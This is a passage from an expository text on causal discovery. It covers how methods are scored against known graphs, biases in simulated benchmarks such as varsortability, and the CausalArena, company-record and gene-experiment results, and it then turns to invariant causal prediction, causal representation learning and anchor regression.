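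The disadvantage is that FoundCause's assumptions are harder to examine. They take up several pages, whereas LiNGAM's can be stated in a sentence and a user can check the residuals. Some of FoundCause's assumptions also matter for decisions. For example, its training labels generally do not count a hidden common cause if the two variables have a correlation below 0.1. But a hidden cause can cancel a real effect, as in the earlier example of a treatment that helped patients but showed no association with recovery. In such a case, the training would reward the network for reporting no hidden cause.

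## How causal discovery performs when the answer is known

Every discovery method described so far recovers the right graph only if its assumptions hold, and observational data can rarely confirm them. Researchers therefore test the methods on systems whose causal graph they already know, because they wrote the simulation or because the graph comes from experts or experiments.

### Three scores for a graph

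Most tests report one or more of these scores:

- F1 combines precision, the share of a method's arrows that are correct, with recall, the share of the true arrows that it found. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 1 for a perfect graph and 0 if no arrow is correct.
- The structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one.
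- The structural intervention distance (SID) is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the estimated graph gives a wrong effect of the first on the second, if we calculate effects by adjusting for the parents in that graph.

These scores can disagree. In the training-course example, the true graph had arrows from the e-mail and the text message to attendance, and from attendance to earnings. Suppose one method finds all three and adds three false arrows, from the e-mail to the text message and from each invitation to earnings. Another method's only mistake is to reverse the arrow between attendance and earnings.

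| Estimated graph | F1 | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three extra arrows | 0.67 | 3 | 0 |
| One reversed arrow | 0.67 | 1 | 4 |

The graphs have the same F1 score, and the one with the reversed arrow has a better SHD. But that graph implies that the course cannot raise earnings, so an employment office that relied on it would cancel the course. The graph with extra arrows gives the right effect for every intervention because all its arrows agree with the true causal order. Its only drawback is some unnecessary adjustment.

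SID is closest to what a decision-maker needs, but it counts all pairs of variables equally, so an error about a large effect that somebody plans to use counts the same as one about variables that nobody would touch. A method that finds nothing can also get the better score on both distances. In a test by Li and colleagues on measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, NOTEARS found none of the seven arrows in the published graph. AVICI found five but also drew seven wrong ones, so NOTEARS had the better SHD (7 against 9) and the better SID (8 against 12).

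### When variance gives away the causal order

NOTEARS favours arrows from less variable quantities to more variable ones, as the train example showed. This ought to be a weakness, yet it recovered simulated graphs remarkably well. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that the usual simulations happen to reward exactly this preference. (DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, which is the form of a causal graph.)

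Varsortability measures how closely the variables' variances follow their causal order. It is the share of directed paths in the true graph that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counted as half. If varsortability is 1, sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order. If it is 0.5, variance carries no information about the order.

To see why it is high in simulations, take an arrow A → B with weight w, where B's other parents are unrelated to A. Then

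variance of B = w² × variance of A + variance from B's other parents + variance of B's noise

A typical simulator draws w, the weight of A's effect on B, at random from between 0.5 and 2 or between −2 and −0.5. Two thirds of these weights are larger than 1 in absolute value, which guarantees that B has a higher variance than A. B's noise often makes its variance higher even when the weight is smaller. Because w² averages 1.75, the variances in a chain of five variables with noise of variance 1 average 1, 2.75, 5.8, 11.2 and 20.6. Across the simulated graphs that Reisach and colleagues used in their main comparison, varsortability, which measures how consistently variance increases from cause to effect, averaged more than 0.94 out of 1.

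Reisach and colleagues then wrote a deliberately naive method called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on all the earlier ones, and keeps arrows only from the useful predictors. On simulated graphs with up to 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and a related method called GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse and failed to recover even the Markov equivalence class. PC and DirectLiNGAM do not use the scale of the data, so rescaling should not affect them.

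Real causes can vary more than their effects. A darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target, but the distance can vary by metres while the miss varies by centimetres. In a well-known dataset on signalling proteins in cells, which Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005, varsortability was 0.57, and NOTEARS no longer had a consistent advantage.

Rescaling leaves some clues to causal direction. In a chain where each weight and each noise variance is 1, the variables have variances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbours are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Rescaling does not change these correlations. Reisach and colleagues found that guessing the causal direction as the one in which correlations grow does better than chance, even though the chain and its reverse are Markov equivalent. This pattern arises because the simulator draws all the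 weights from one distribution and all the noise from another.

Newer simulators are designed to avoid such clues. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Rebecca Herman and colleagues that generates models without units of measurement, to reduce patterns that sorting could exploit. CausalProfiler, from the same year, generates tests across a wider range of settings, so that a method cannot score well just because it suits one simulator.

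### CausalArena

In September 2026 Li and colleagues released CausalArena, a set of 1,200 causal models in three families. The 1,000 synthetic models have between 10 and 100 unnamed variables and combine many kinds of graph, mechanism and noise. Another 100, the semantic models, simulate everyday processes. One follows wildfire smoke from outdoor air through an official monitor, a shelter alert and a household air filter to people's symptoms. The last 100, the formula models, are built around scientific equations, such as the one that converts air pressure at a weather station to pressure at sea level. Language models helped write the semantic and formula models. The true graph of each is certain, but how realistic it is remains a matter of judgement.

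Each method received 1,000 records from each model. CausalArena also includes 13 real tables with published graphs. Li and colleagues' control method puts the variables in a random order and regresses each one on those before it. The table shows average F1 on observational data alone for the control and eight of the 17 other methods. GIES extends GES so that it can also use experimental data, and CauScale is a pretrained model designed for large graphs.

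| Method | Synthetic | Semantic | Formula | Real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| GIES | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| CauScale | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Random order | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

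Methods that did well in one family often did not do well in another. CauScale clearly beat the control on synthetic models but only equalled it on semantic ones. FoundCause led in all three simulated families but only matched the control on the real tables, where CDFM came first. Eight of the 17 methods scored below the control on the real tables.

That comparison is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. The control draws many arrows, so it finds some true ones by luck, but its average SHD on the real tables was 60. LiNGAM had the best SHD of all the methods, at 24, but the second-worst F1. Scores also varied widely from table to table, and the published graphs come from experts or from partial experimental evidence, so some of the results counted as errors may be correct. Still, someone choosing a method for a new table could not rely on how the methods ranked in simulations.

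More data helped only up to a point. On synthetic models with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 was 0.43 with 100 records, 0.64 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 10,000. Most other methods also levelled off by about 2,000 records.

Li and colleagues tested whether overlap between training and test simulations could explain the pretrained models' scores. According to the published descriptions of the models' training data, FoundCause's covered 13 of the 16 kinds of mechanism in CausalArena, and CauScale's covered three. They then compared each model with four graph-search methods, separately for the kinds of simulation it had trained on and the kinds it had not. FoundCause's F1 was about 60% higher than the graph-search methods' on both. TabCausal's was about 26% higher on the kinds it had trained on and about 22% higher on the rest.

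Known overlap therefore does not explain the ranking on synthetic models. But an unfamiliar kind of noise in a simulator is a smaller change than a move to real data, which is where FoundCause lost its lead. Li and colleagues have so far published only half of the models, since developers could train on any that are public. (They also developed TabCausal, though it did not come first in any of the observational tests.)

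Blöbaum and colleagues report that their own model, FoundCause, had the highest average F1 on 14 datasets, at 0.531, just ahead of GRaSP, a conventional search method, at 0.516. But FoundCause was the best method on only three of the datasets, and some of the 14 contain data simulated from graphs that experts drew.

Another test measured how often methods could identify which of two real variables causes the other, using 102 pairs with a known answer. DirectLiNGAM got 49% right, no better than tossing a coin, and FoundCause got 76.5%. Some of the pairs come from the same source, and when those were given less weight, FoundCause's accuracy was 68.4%, slightly below the 69.8% of SLOPPY, an older method designed for pairs.

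The results for hidden common causes were much worse. Blöbaum and colleagues removed a random 15% of the variables from each of the 14 datasets and tested how well each method identified which pairs of the remaining variables had a hidden common cause. The F1 score was 0.087 for FoundCause and 0.064 for FCI. Neither method would usually have given a decision-maker a correct warning of a hidden common cause.

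### Company records

Business and medical records are often harder to learn from than the datasets in such tests, because interventions are rare and outcomes have extreme values. Jonnalagedda and colleagues studied 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters. Their data cover 71 types of corporate action, such as exit plans and personnel changes, and 11 financial statement items, such as revenue and equity.

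Three annotators who did not see the data judged whether each action directly affects each item through an accounting mechanism. Based on their labels, 222 action-item pairs were classified as direct and 429 as not direct, and the researchers left out another 130 as uncertain. Each method then ranked the pairs, and its AUC measures how well it placed the direct ones above the others.

When the researchers compared pairs that shared an action, the discovery methods had AUCs from 0.528 to 0.700. Plain cross-correlation, which measures how closely an item moves with earlier actions, had an AUC of 0.824. These figures overstate how well all the methods perform, because the researchers chose the settings by how well they scored on the same labels.

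But cross-correlation's score of 0.824 also overstates how well it identified the effects of particular actions. Some financial items have many direct causes among the actions, and others have almost none. Jonnalagedda and colleagues scored 0.860 without using the company data, by rating each action-item pair according to how often the annotators had called other actions direct causes of the same item. To remove this advantage, they also ranked pairs that shared an item against each other. Cross-correlation then scored 0.643, still above the best discovery method's 0.579, though the gap was within the range of uncertainty.

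One reason is that many actions are rare. Even a simple comparison of companies that did and did not take an action needs about 752 occurrences of the action to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Forty of the 71 actions happened less often than that, and they account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. More records would help with this problem, though not with Markov equivalence.

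Rarity was not the only obstacle. PC has to select which variables to condition on, so the researchers tried choosing them from the experts' graph instead. To test whether a variable was a direct cause of an item such as income or cash flow, they conditioned on all the item's other direct causes. If the graph were complete and correct, only the direct pairs should have stayed dependent. But the AUC fell from 0.647 to 0.533 on the unscaled data. Across four ways of preparing the data, between 64% and 83% of the associations they had detected for pairs labelled not direct remained after conditioning.

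Hidden common causes, arrows missing from the experts' graph, or the limits of the statistical tests could explain this. The labels are expert judgements that nobody has checked by experiment, and all three annotators agreed on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. A low score on these data therefore does not prove that a method is wrong about the companies.

### Gene experiments

Biology offers stronger evidence, because researchers can change the activity of a gene in a cell and measure the effect on other genes. *CausalBench* (2022) uses more than 400,000 measurements from such experiments to score estimated gene networks. Methods that used the experimental data did no better than methods that used only observations, and causal methods did no better than non-causal ones. These results also differed from those on synthetic data. In CausalArena, replacing 200 of the 1,000 records with experimental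 ones raised or lowered average F1 in the simulated families by at most 0.08.

Causal graphs are used to predict effects, so other researchers test those predictions directly. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with very simple rules. Five were foundation models, which are trained on data from large collections of cells before being adapted to a task.

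The data came from experiments that raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The simplest serious baseline adds the two single effects. If raising gene A increases another gene's log activity by 1 and raising gene B increases it by 0.5, the baseline predicts an increase of 1.5 for both together. All seven models had clearly larger errors than this baseline. It never predicts that two genes will interact, so a deep model should have an advantage there, but none of the models found interactions better than a rule that always predicts no change from untreated cells.

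Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested models on single genes whose experiments were left out of training. No model consistently beat the average of the training experiments. The best predictions came from a linear model trained first on experiments on a different type of cell. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit. This fits the causal hierarchy theorem, although the theorem does not specify the size of the benefit. The tests covered only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

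The choice of metric may have affected these results. *Diversity by Design* (2025) warns that some metrics reward a model for predicting the same average response to every change. Such a metric can make an uninformative rule look as good as a useful model. One remedy is to calibrate the metric with a prediction known to be uninformative (a negative control) and one known to be good (a positive control). Jonnalagedda and colleagues report that when Miller and colleagues did this in 2026, the simple rules no longer matched the deep models.

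That has not settled the matter. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as established models on ten datasets. *The Delta Gap* (November 2026) scores models on the change in each gene's activity instead of its level. Most genes respond little to any one experiment, so even a prediction of no change can correlate well with the levels. When scored on changes, a simple linear rule beat every deep model tested, and GEARS, one of the best-known models, had a correlation of only 0.076. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use. A biologist looking for the one gene to target needs accurate predictions of how experiments differ, which an average response cannot provide.

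### Test rigs and better simulations

In 2025, Juan Gamella, Jonas Peters and Peter Bühlmann described the Causal Chambers, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel they built for testing. The measurements are real, and researchers can set parts of each system and see what changes, which gives them much better grounds for the causal graph than an expert's opinion. CausalArena includes both among its real tables. But both systems are small and orderly, so a method that works on them has not been tested on problems such as unrecorded frailty or an action that companies take a few dozen times in eight years.

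In *Causal Machine Learning Requires Rigorous Synthetic Experiments for Broader Adoption*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers need better simulations, not fewer. Only a simulation provides the answer to every causal question, including what would have happened to the same patient under another treatment. It also lets researchers break one assumption at a time and measure how much the method's results worsen. In practice, most tests use simulated data that satisfy all of a method's assumptions, so they show little about how it will perform when those assumptions fail.

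Their argument seems right, within limits. A simulation can show how much a hidden confounder harms a method, but not whether a particular hospital's records have one. As Poinsot and colleagues acknowledge, a simulation can only include features that researchers know how to model.

Basing a simulation on real data does not avoid the problem. RealCause, a popular tool, learns to imitate a dataset and then generates test data with a known treatment effect. Researchers first reproduced its published result on a dataset where the true average effect was 4.02, and RealCause was off by only 0.17. When they repeated the process with 20 different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, the error rose as high as 1.77. Across 100 versions of the dataset, the error averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. A method that ranked best with one seed in these tests could rank among the worst with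 another.

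## Learning structure from experiments and changing environments

Most of the methods so far choose between Markov equivalent graphs by making assumptions about the mechanisms. An experiment is more direct, because graphs that imply the same independences can differ in which other variables change when an experimenter sets the value of one variable.

### What one experiment settles

Suppose a survey asks people about their stress, sleep and mood on the same day, and stress and mood are independent given sleep. Two chains and a fork fit this result. The table shows which of the other variables would change if an experimenter set people's sleep or their stress.

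| Graph | Response to setting sleep | Response to setting stress |
|---|---|---|
| Stress → sleep → mood | mood | sleep and mood |
| Stress ← sleep ← mood | stress | none |
| Stress ← sleep → mood | stress and mood | none |

Setting sleep distinguishes all three graphs. Setting stress may not, because two graphs remain if nothing responds.

Two graphs are interventionally equivalent for a given set of experiments if the results of those experiments cannot distinguish them. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for this when the set includes passive observation. The graphs are equivalent if, for every experiment, deleting the arrows into the variables it sets leaves both graphs with the same adjacencies and the same unshielded colliders. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*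 (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) shows that interventional equivalence classes divide the ordinary Markov equivalence classes more finely.

The invented hospital's records fit six graphs, but a single randomised trial of the treatment can identify the right one, even if the order of events is unknown. In the trial, treatment and severity are independent but both are related to survival, so survival must be a collider with an arrow from each. Treatment and severity are related in the ordinary records, but treatment does not affect severity in the trial, so the arrow between them must run from severity to treatment.

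Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) show in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that if each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to find the causal structure of N variables (when N is more than 2), and that the worst case requires all N − 1. In the worst case, the graph joins every pair of variables, and the experimenter keeps picking the variable that comes last in the causal order among those not yet sorted. None of the other unsorted variables respond, so each experiment shows only that the chosen variable comes after them. Ten variables could therefore take nine experiments, although five would be enough if the experimenter happened to pick every second variable in the causal order.

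Randomising many variables at once, independently of one another, takes far fewer experiments than randomising one at a time. For N variables it takes log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, which is 4 for ten variables and 10 for a thousand. The variables are numbered in binary, and the kth experiment randomises those whose kth digit is 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so some experiment will randomise one of them and not the other.

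These counts assume causal sufficiency, faithfulness, no feedback and no sample selection. They also assume unlimited data, so that every experiment reveals the exact independences. But a decision-maker rarely needs the whole graph. Someone deciding whether to offer a treatment needs to know its effect, and one trial can estimate that whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

### Natural changes as experiments

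Many experiments would be too expensive or unethical, but systems also change without an experimenter. Montagna and Locatello cite a study in which David Card and Alan Krueger compared employment in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, with employment in Pennsylvania, which had not. Such changes are usually less controlled than a trial. Assigning treatment by coin toss is a hard intervention, which removes a variable's dependence on its parents. Changes outside a trial can be soft interventions, which alter the variable's mechanism but keep some of that dependence, and often nobody knows which mechanisms changed.

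In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) state the principle that makes these changes useful, called independent causal mechanisms. It holds that the mechanisms of a system neither influence one another nor carry information about one another, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. From this they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in the distribution usually comes from only a few mechanisms changing. As with the Austrian and Swiss weather stations, most factors of the causal split should then stay the same, while many factors of another split may change together.

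The earlier epidemic example shows how this can reveal causal direction. The disease became more common, but the symptom appeared as often as before among the sick and among the healthy. If we split the joint distribution into the probability of disease and the probability of the symptom given disease, only the first factor changes. If we split it the other way, both factors change, because the symptom becomes more common and the people who have it are more likely to be sick. The hypothesis therefore favours disease → symptom, although both graphs fit the data from either period alone perfectly.

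An ordinary discovery algorithm can make this comparison if someone pools the data and adds a column for the environment. Chen and colleagues describe this approach, called Joint Causal Inference. In the example, the extra column records the period. Period and symptom are independent given disease, so PC joins period to disease and disease to symptom. Nothing else in the data can affect the period, so the first arrow must point to disease. Disease is not a collider, so the second arrow must point to the symptom. The period has the same role as the text messages in the training-course example. If the disease had also mutated during the epidemic, both mechanisms would have changed, and the direction between disease and symptom would have remained undetermined.

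Hidden variables can make mechanisms appear to change together. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) uses this to detect them. If a hidden variable affects both X and Y and its distribution changes, X and Y will both relate differently to their recorded causes in the same environments. When true mechanisms change rarely and independently, repeated joint changes suggest a hidden common cause or a selected sample. Selection disturbs all the recorded ancestors of the variable it acts on, while a hidden cause disturbs only the variables it affects directly, so the pattern can distinguish the two. The method needs a causal graph, but in simulations an estimated graph worked about as well as the true one.

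Montagna and Locatello prove that three environments can determine the whole graph, for any number of variables and any invertible mechanisms, meaning that the values of the variables determine the values of all the noise terms. The proof assumes that there are no hidden common causes. It also requires almost the opposite of a sparse shift: every variable's noise distribution must change between the environments, while the functions stay the same. An epidemic that changed only the prevalence of a disease would not meet this condition. They tested the result only on synthetic data.

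### Invariant causal prediction

Someone who wants to change one outcome may need only its direct causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, introduced a method that looks for these without estimating the rest of the graph. If no environment alters the mechanism of the target Y, and Y shares no hidden causes with the features, then the distribution of Y given all its direct causes is the same in every environment. The method, invariant causal prediction, works backwards from this:

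1. Choose an error rate α, such as 5%.
2. For every set of features, including the empty set, test at level α whether the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every environment. In a linear model, one can regress Y on the features using all the data, then compare the mean and variance of the residuals across environments.
3. Output the features that appear in every set that passed.

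Take the earlier example in which rainfall (X₁) affects the river (Y), and the river affects a gauge (X₂). The first environment is the original set-up. In the second, someone has shifted the gauge by 1, or average rainfall has risen by 1, or both. With enough data, the tests give these results:

| Features | Gauge shifts | Gauge and rainfall shift | Rainfall shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | fail | fail |
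| X₁ | pass | pass | pass |
| X₂ | fail | fail | fail |
| X₁ and X₂ | fail | fail | pass |
| Output | empty | X₁ | X₁ |

If only the gauge shifts, the river level's distribution stays the same, so the empty set passes. The output is then empty, even though rainfall is a cause, because no feature appears in every passing set. If rainfall shifts too, the average river level rises and the empty set fails. The gauge alone also fails, because the best prediction from it changes from ⅔X₂ to ⅔X₂ − ⅓. Only the set containing just rainfall passes, so the output is X₁. An ordinary regression on the pooled data would use both features.

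Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the output contains only true causes. The set of all direct causes is one of the sets tested, and if it passes, the output contains only direct causes. A valid test rejects this set with probability at most α. Only this one test has to be right, so no correction for multiple testing is needed, even for the 1,024 sets that ten features produce. The guarantee does not require faithfulness or knowledge of which mechanisms changed.

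However, the output may leave out causes or be empty. With only one environment it is always empty, apart from false alarms, because the empty set is trivially invariant. In a linear model with normal noise, the method can find all the direct causes if, for every variable except Y, some experiment sets that variable alone to a value other than its usual mean. In some graphs, one change to one cause is enough. Coincidences can still make the method miss a cause. For example, if average rainfall rises by 1 while the gauge shifts by exactly 0.5, the two changes cancel in the prediction from the gauge. Both {X₁} and {X₂} then pass, and the output is empty.

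Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes the sets that pass as exactly those containing all the direct causes of Y and none of its descendants, provided that such coincidences are absent and the environments differ enough. Adding an irrelevant variable, such as the price of bread, to the direct causes therefore gives another invariant set. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set but not the only one, so the method takes the intersection.

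Simulations by Peters and colleagues show both the guarantee and its price. They generated 1,000 datasets in each of 100 scenarios with linear mechanisms and normal noise. Invariant causal prediction kept its rate of false claims at or below the intended 5%, while every other method had rates of 40% or more in some scenarios. But it was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 scenarios, compared with 54 for LiNGAM. (LiNGAM has something to work with here because pooling normal noise from different environments can produce a distribution that isn't normal.)

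The guarantee also depends on having a valid test, which is harder to get in nonlinear systems. Patel compared several tests that should each have rejected the true set of causes 5% of the time. The generalised covariance measure, a regression-based test that Shah and Peters proposed, rejected it in at least 97% of runs. This test has to predict the environment from the features, which it can do almost perfectly when the environments differ a lot. Patel's preferred test had error rates of 6% to 9%. Large differences between environments reveal more about the causes but leave fewer comparable cases.

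Even with that test, the method needed a lot of data. In eight simulated systems with 1,000 features and four true causes, it found on average 41% of the causes with 2,000 samples and almost none with 1,000. Searching for invariant sets is also difficult when there are many features. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that, even with two environments and linear models, deciding whether any non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard. In practice, users limit set size or first select a few promising features.

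### Altered targets and hidden confounders

Invariant causal prediction assumes that no environment alters the target's own mechanism. The epidemic violates this assumption when disease is the target, because it changes the disease's mechanism. If the symptom is the only feature, both the empty set and the set containing only the symptom fail the test. This failure is harmless because the method makes no claim when every set fails.

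A worse failure is possible. Suppose a dam raises the river by 1, and someone shifts the gauge by 0.5 at the same time. Rainfall alone no longer passes, since the river is now higher for the same rainfall. But the best prediction from the gauge is still ⅔X₂, because the two shifts cancel. The gauge alone therefore passes, and the method reports it as a cause of the river level. Under assumptions that exclude such coincidences, Peters and colleagues show that the output will at worst include indirect causes of the target. For users who think that at most a few environments altered the target, they suggest accepting any set that is invariant across all but that many environments.

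Hidden confounders break invariance in a different way. Let X be the hours someone spends on a training course, Y their later earnings and H their motivation, which nobody recorded:

- X := H + U
- Y := X + H + N

The true effect of X on Y is 1. In the first town, H, U and N are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. In the second town, attendance varies more for reasons unrelated to motivation, so the variance of U is 3. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1.5 in the first town and 1.25 in the second, so the set {X} fails. The empty set also fails because earnings vary more in the second town, so the method again makes no claim.

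But a weaker kind of invariance still holds. The difference Y − X equals H + N, which has the same distribution in both towns. We can therefore look for a coefficient b that gives Y − bX the same distribution everywhere, and only b = 1 works. Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, examine when each kind of invariance holds. If a hidden variable merely lies between a recorded cause and the target, and no environment alters it, ordinary invariance still holds and the recorded cause counts as direct. If the hidden variable is a confounder, only the weaker kind can hold. Testing for the weaker kind is much slower with many features, because ordinary regression no longer gives the coefficients to test.

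Ni describes a related method for linear systems, BACKSHIFT, which compares covariances between environments. From the first town to the second, the variance of X rises from 2 to 4 and its covariance with Y rises from 3 to 5. Both increase by 2, so the ratio of the increases is 1, which is the true effect. Subtracting one town's figures from the other's removes the contribution of motivation, which is the same in both.

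Both approaches fail if the distribution of the hidden confounder changes. Suppose the variance of H rises to 3 in the second town and the variance of U stays at 1. The covariance now rises by 4 and the variance of X by 2, which suggests an effect of 2. The weaker invariance test also selects b = 2, which satisfies it exactly. An employment office would expect twice the true benefit from each extra hour of training and could not detect the error from these data.

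### When the causal variables are not given

So far, each column of the data has been a variable that someone could act on, such as treatment or attendance. A camera instead records pixels, and changing a pixel does not change the scene. Schölkopf and colleagues call the task of finding the underlying variables causal representation learning. In the usual model, the causal variables Z are latent, meaning that nobody records them directly, and an unknown function g, called the mixing, turns them into an image g(Z). The aim is to recover both Z and its causal graph.

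Unsupervised learning, which uses only the images, cannot do this in general. Suppose pictures of a room differ only in the brightness of a red lamp, Z₁, and a blue lamp, Z₂, which are independent standard normal variables when measured from their averages. Now define

W₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2 and W₂ = (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2

These are also independent standard normal variables, and Z₁ and Z₂ can be computed from them. A model built on W₁ and W₂ can therefore generate the same pictures as one built on the two lamps. Non-normal variables don't help if the mixing can be any smooth function, because one can transform each variable to a normal one, combine them as above, and transform them back. More pictures would not distinguish the two models either. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar point about features that researchers extract from neural networks, which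 can be easy to interpret without being the only ones that fit the data.

Dimming only the red lamp would separate the two descriptions, because it changes Z₁ alone but changes both W₁ and W₂. If we know that each intervention acts on a single causal variable, the description in terms of lamps is the one that fits. Researchers have worked out how many interventions of this kind are enough under various assumptions:

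- If the mixing and the mechanisms are linear, one hard intervention on each latent variable is enough, according to *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022).
- With two latent variables and a general mixing, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) needs observational data and one hard intervention on each variable, without being told which intervention acted on which variable.
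- For any number of latent variables, *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) needs two hard interventions on each, with no restriction on the form of the mechanisms.

Intervening on several latent variables at once can reduce the number of experiments needed, as it does when the variables are known. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) cites a result that 2 log₂(n) experiments, with the logarithm rounded up, are enough for n latent variables under linear mixing, which means eight experiments for ten variables. The result requires experiments that fix variables at constant values, and the same number may not be enough if the experiments randomise them.

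Even with ideal interventions, the learned variables may come in any order and in any units, so "variable 1" could be the blue lamp's brightness on an unfamiliar scale. If the mixing is linear, the scale can differ only by a constant factor, but a general mixing allows any invertible transformation. Soft interventions leave more ambiguity. Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, prove that perfect interventions can identify the latent variables up to order and scale, but that with imperfect ones each estimate may still be a blend of a few variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs a case that meets the conditions for identification up to order and scale, yet yields a model that gives wrong predictions about interventions.

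The conditions are also hard to meet in practice. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) notes that most of these theorems require interventions on every latent variable, which experiments on cells rarely provide. It aims instead to separate the factors that respond to an experiment from those that do not. Checking whether a method has found the right variables requires knowing them, so researchers often test on computer-generated images. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports recovering the true factors behind such images before applying its method to cells, where the true factors are unknown.

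*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a system can learn a causal graph from images of simulated scenes, such as rows of dominoes. The researchers made the task easier by labelling the training images with the value of each variable, so the system had to find only the graph. A neural network first learns to read the variables from the images. The system then sets the variables to known values, one after another, and corrects the network's readings to match. This matters for acting because a command to tilt a domino by 20° is useless if the model measures tilt on a different scale. Finally, independence tests like those in PC give a partly directed graph, and further experiments direct the remaining lines.

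In a controlled test on dominoes, adding 1,800 experimental records recovered the true graph, while adding 1,800 observational records left six edges undirected. Doubling both numbers did not change these results. Choosing each experiment by how many edges it might direct required as many records as experimenting on each variable in turn.

On the full set of eight tasks, the structural Hamming distance between the estimated and true graphs was 0 for two tasks and between 4 and 9 for the others. On a task that involved balancing objects, the distance was 6 even though there were only five variables, and therefore ten pairs of variables. An older method had a distance of 4 on that task, although the methods did not all receive the same information.

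## Whether causal features predict better in new places

The direct causes of an outcome show how to change it, but in tests on real data they have mostly not predicted it better in new environments. Many researchers hoped they would, because a mechanism may stay the same from place to place while other correlations change. A model that uses only direct causes ought then to keep its accuracy in a new environment, and a theorem supports this idea.

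### The worst-case guarantee

In the river example, rainfall X₁ determines the river level Y up to noise with variance 1, and the river determines the gauge reading X₂. Consider every predictor of the form aX₁ + bX₂. Suppose that in a new place some outside influence sets rainfall to x₁ and the gauge to x₂. The river is then at x₁ + N, and the mean squared error is

1 + ((1 − a)x₁ − bx₂)²

The causal predictor (a = 1, b = 0) has an error of 1 regardless of the influence. For any other weights, we can make the error arbitrarily large by choosing x₁ and x₂, so the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error.

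Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the general form of the argument:

error of the causal predictor in the new place ≤ min over predictors f of (max over interventions of the error of f)

It holds under these conditions:

- The features include every direct cause of the target.
- The target's mechanism is the same in the new place.
- The new place differs from the old one only through interventions on the features, which may be arbitrarily large.
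- The predictor uses the target's true mechanism. Ordinary regression on the direct causes recovers it only if no hidden confounder links them to the target.

The guarantee is about the worst case, and most places are less extreme. Using the gauge halves the error if nobody touches it, and rainfall alone predicts better only when someone displaces the gauge by more than about 1.41.

### Anchor regression

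A forecaster who knows a limit on how large the shift can be can do better than either extreme. Suppose the shift changes the gauge reading by at most C in either direction. With weight b on the gauge and 1 − b on rainfall, the largest possible error is (1 − b)² + b² + b²C², which is smallest when b = 1/(2 + C²).

| Largest displacement C | Best weight on the gauge | Worst error with that weight | Worst error with weight 0.5 | Rainfall alone |
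|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 2.75 | 1 |

Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, finds compromises of this kind from data. It needs an anchor, a variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as the environment. It splits each prediction error into the average error in that environment and the remainder, and then minimises

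mean square of the remainder + γ × mean square of the environments' average errors

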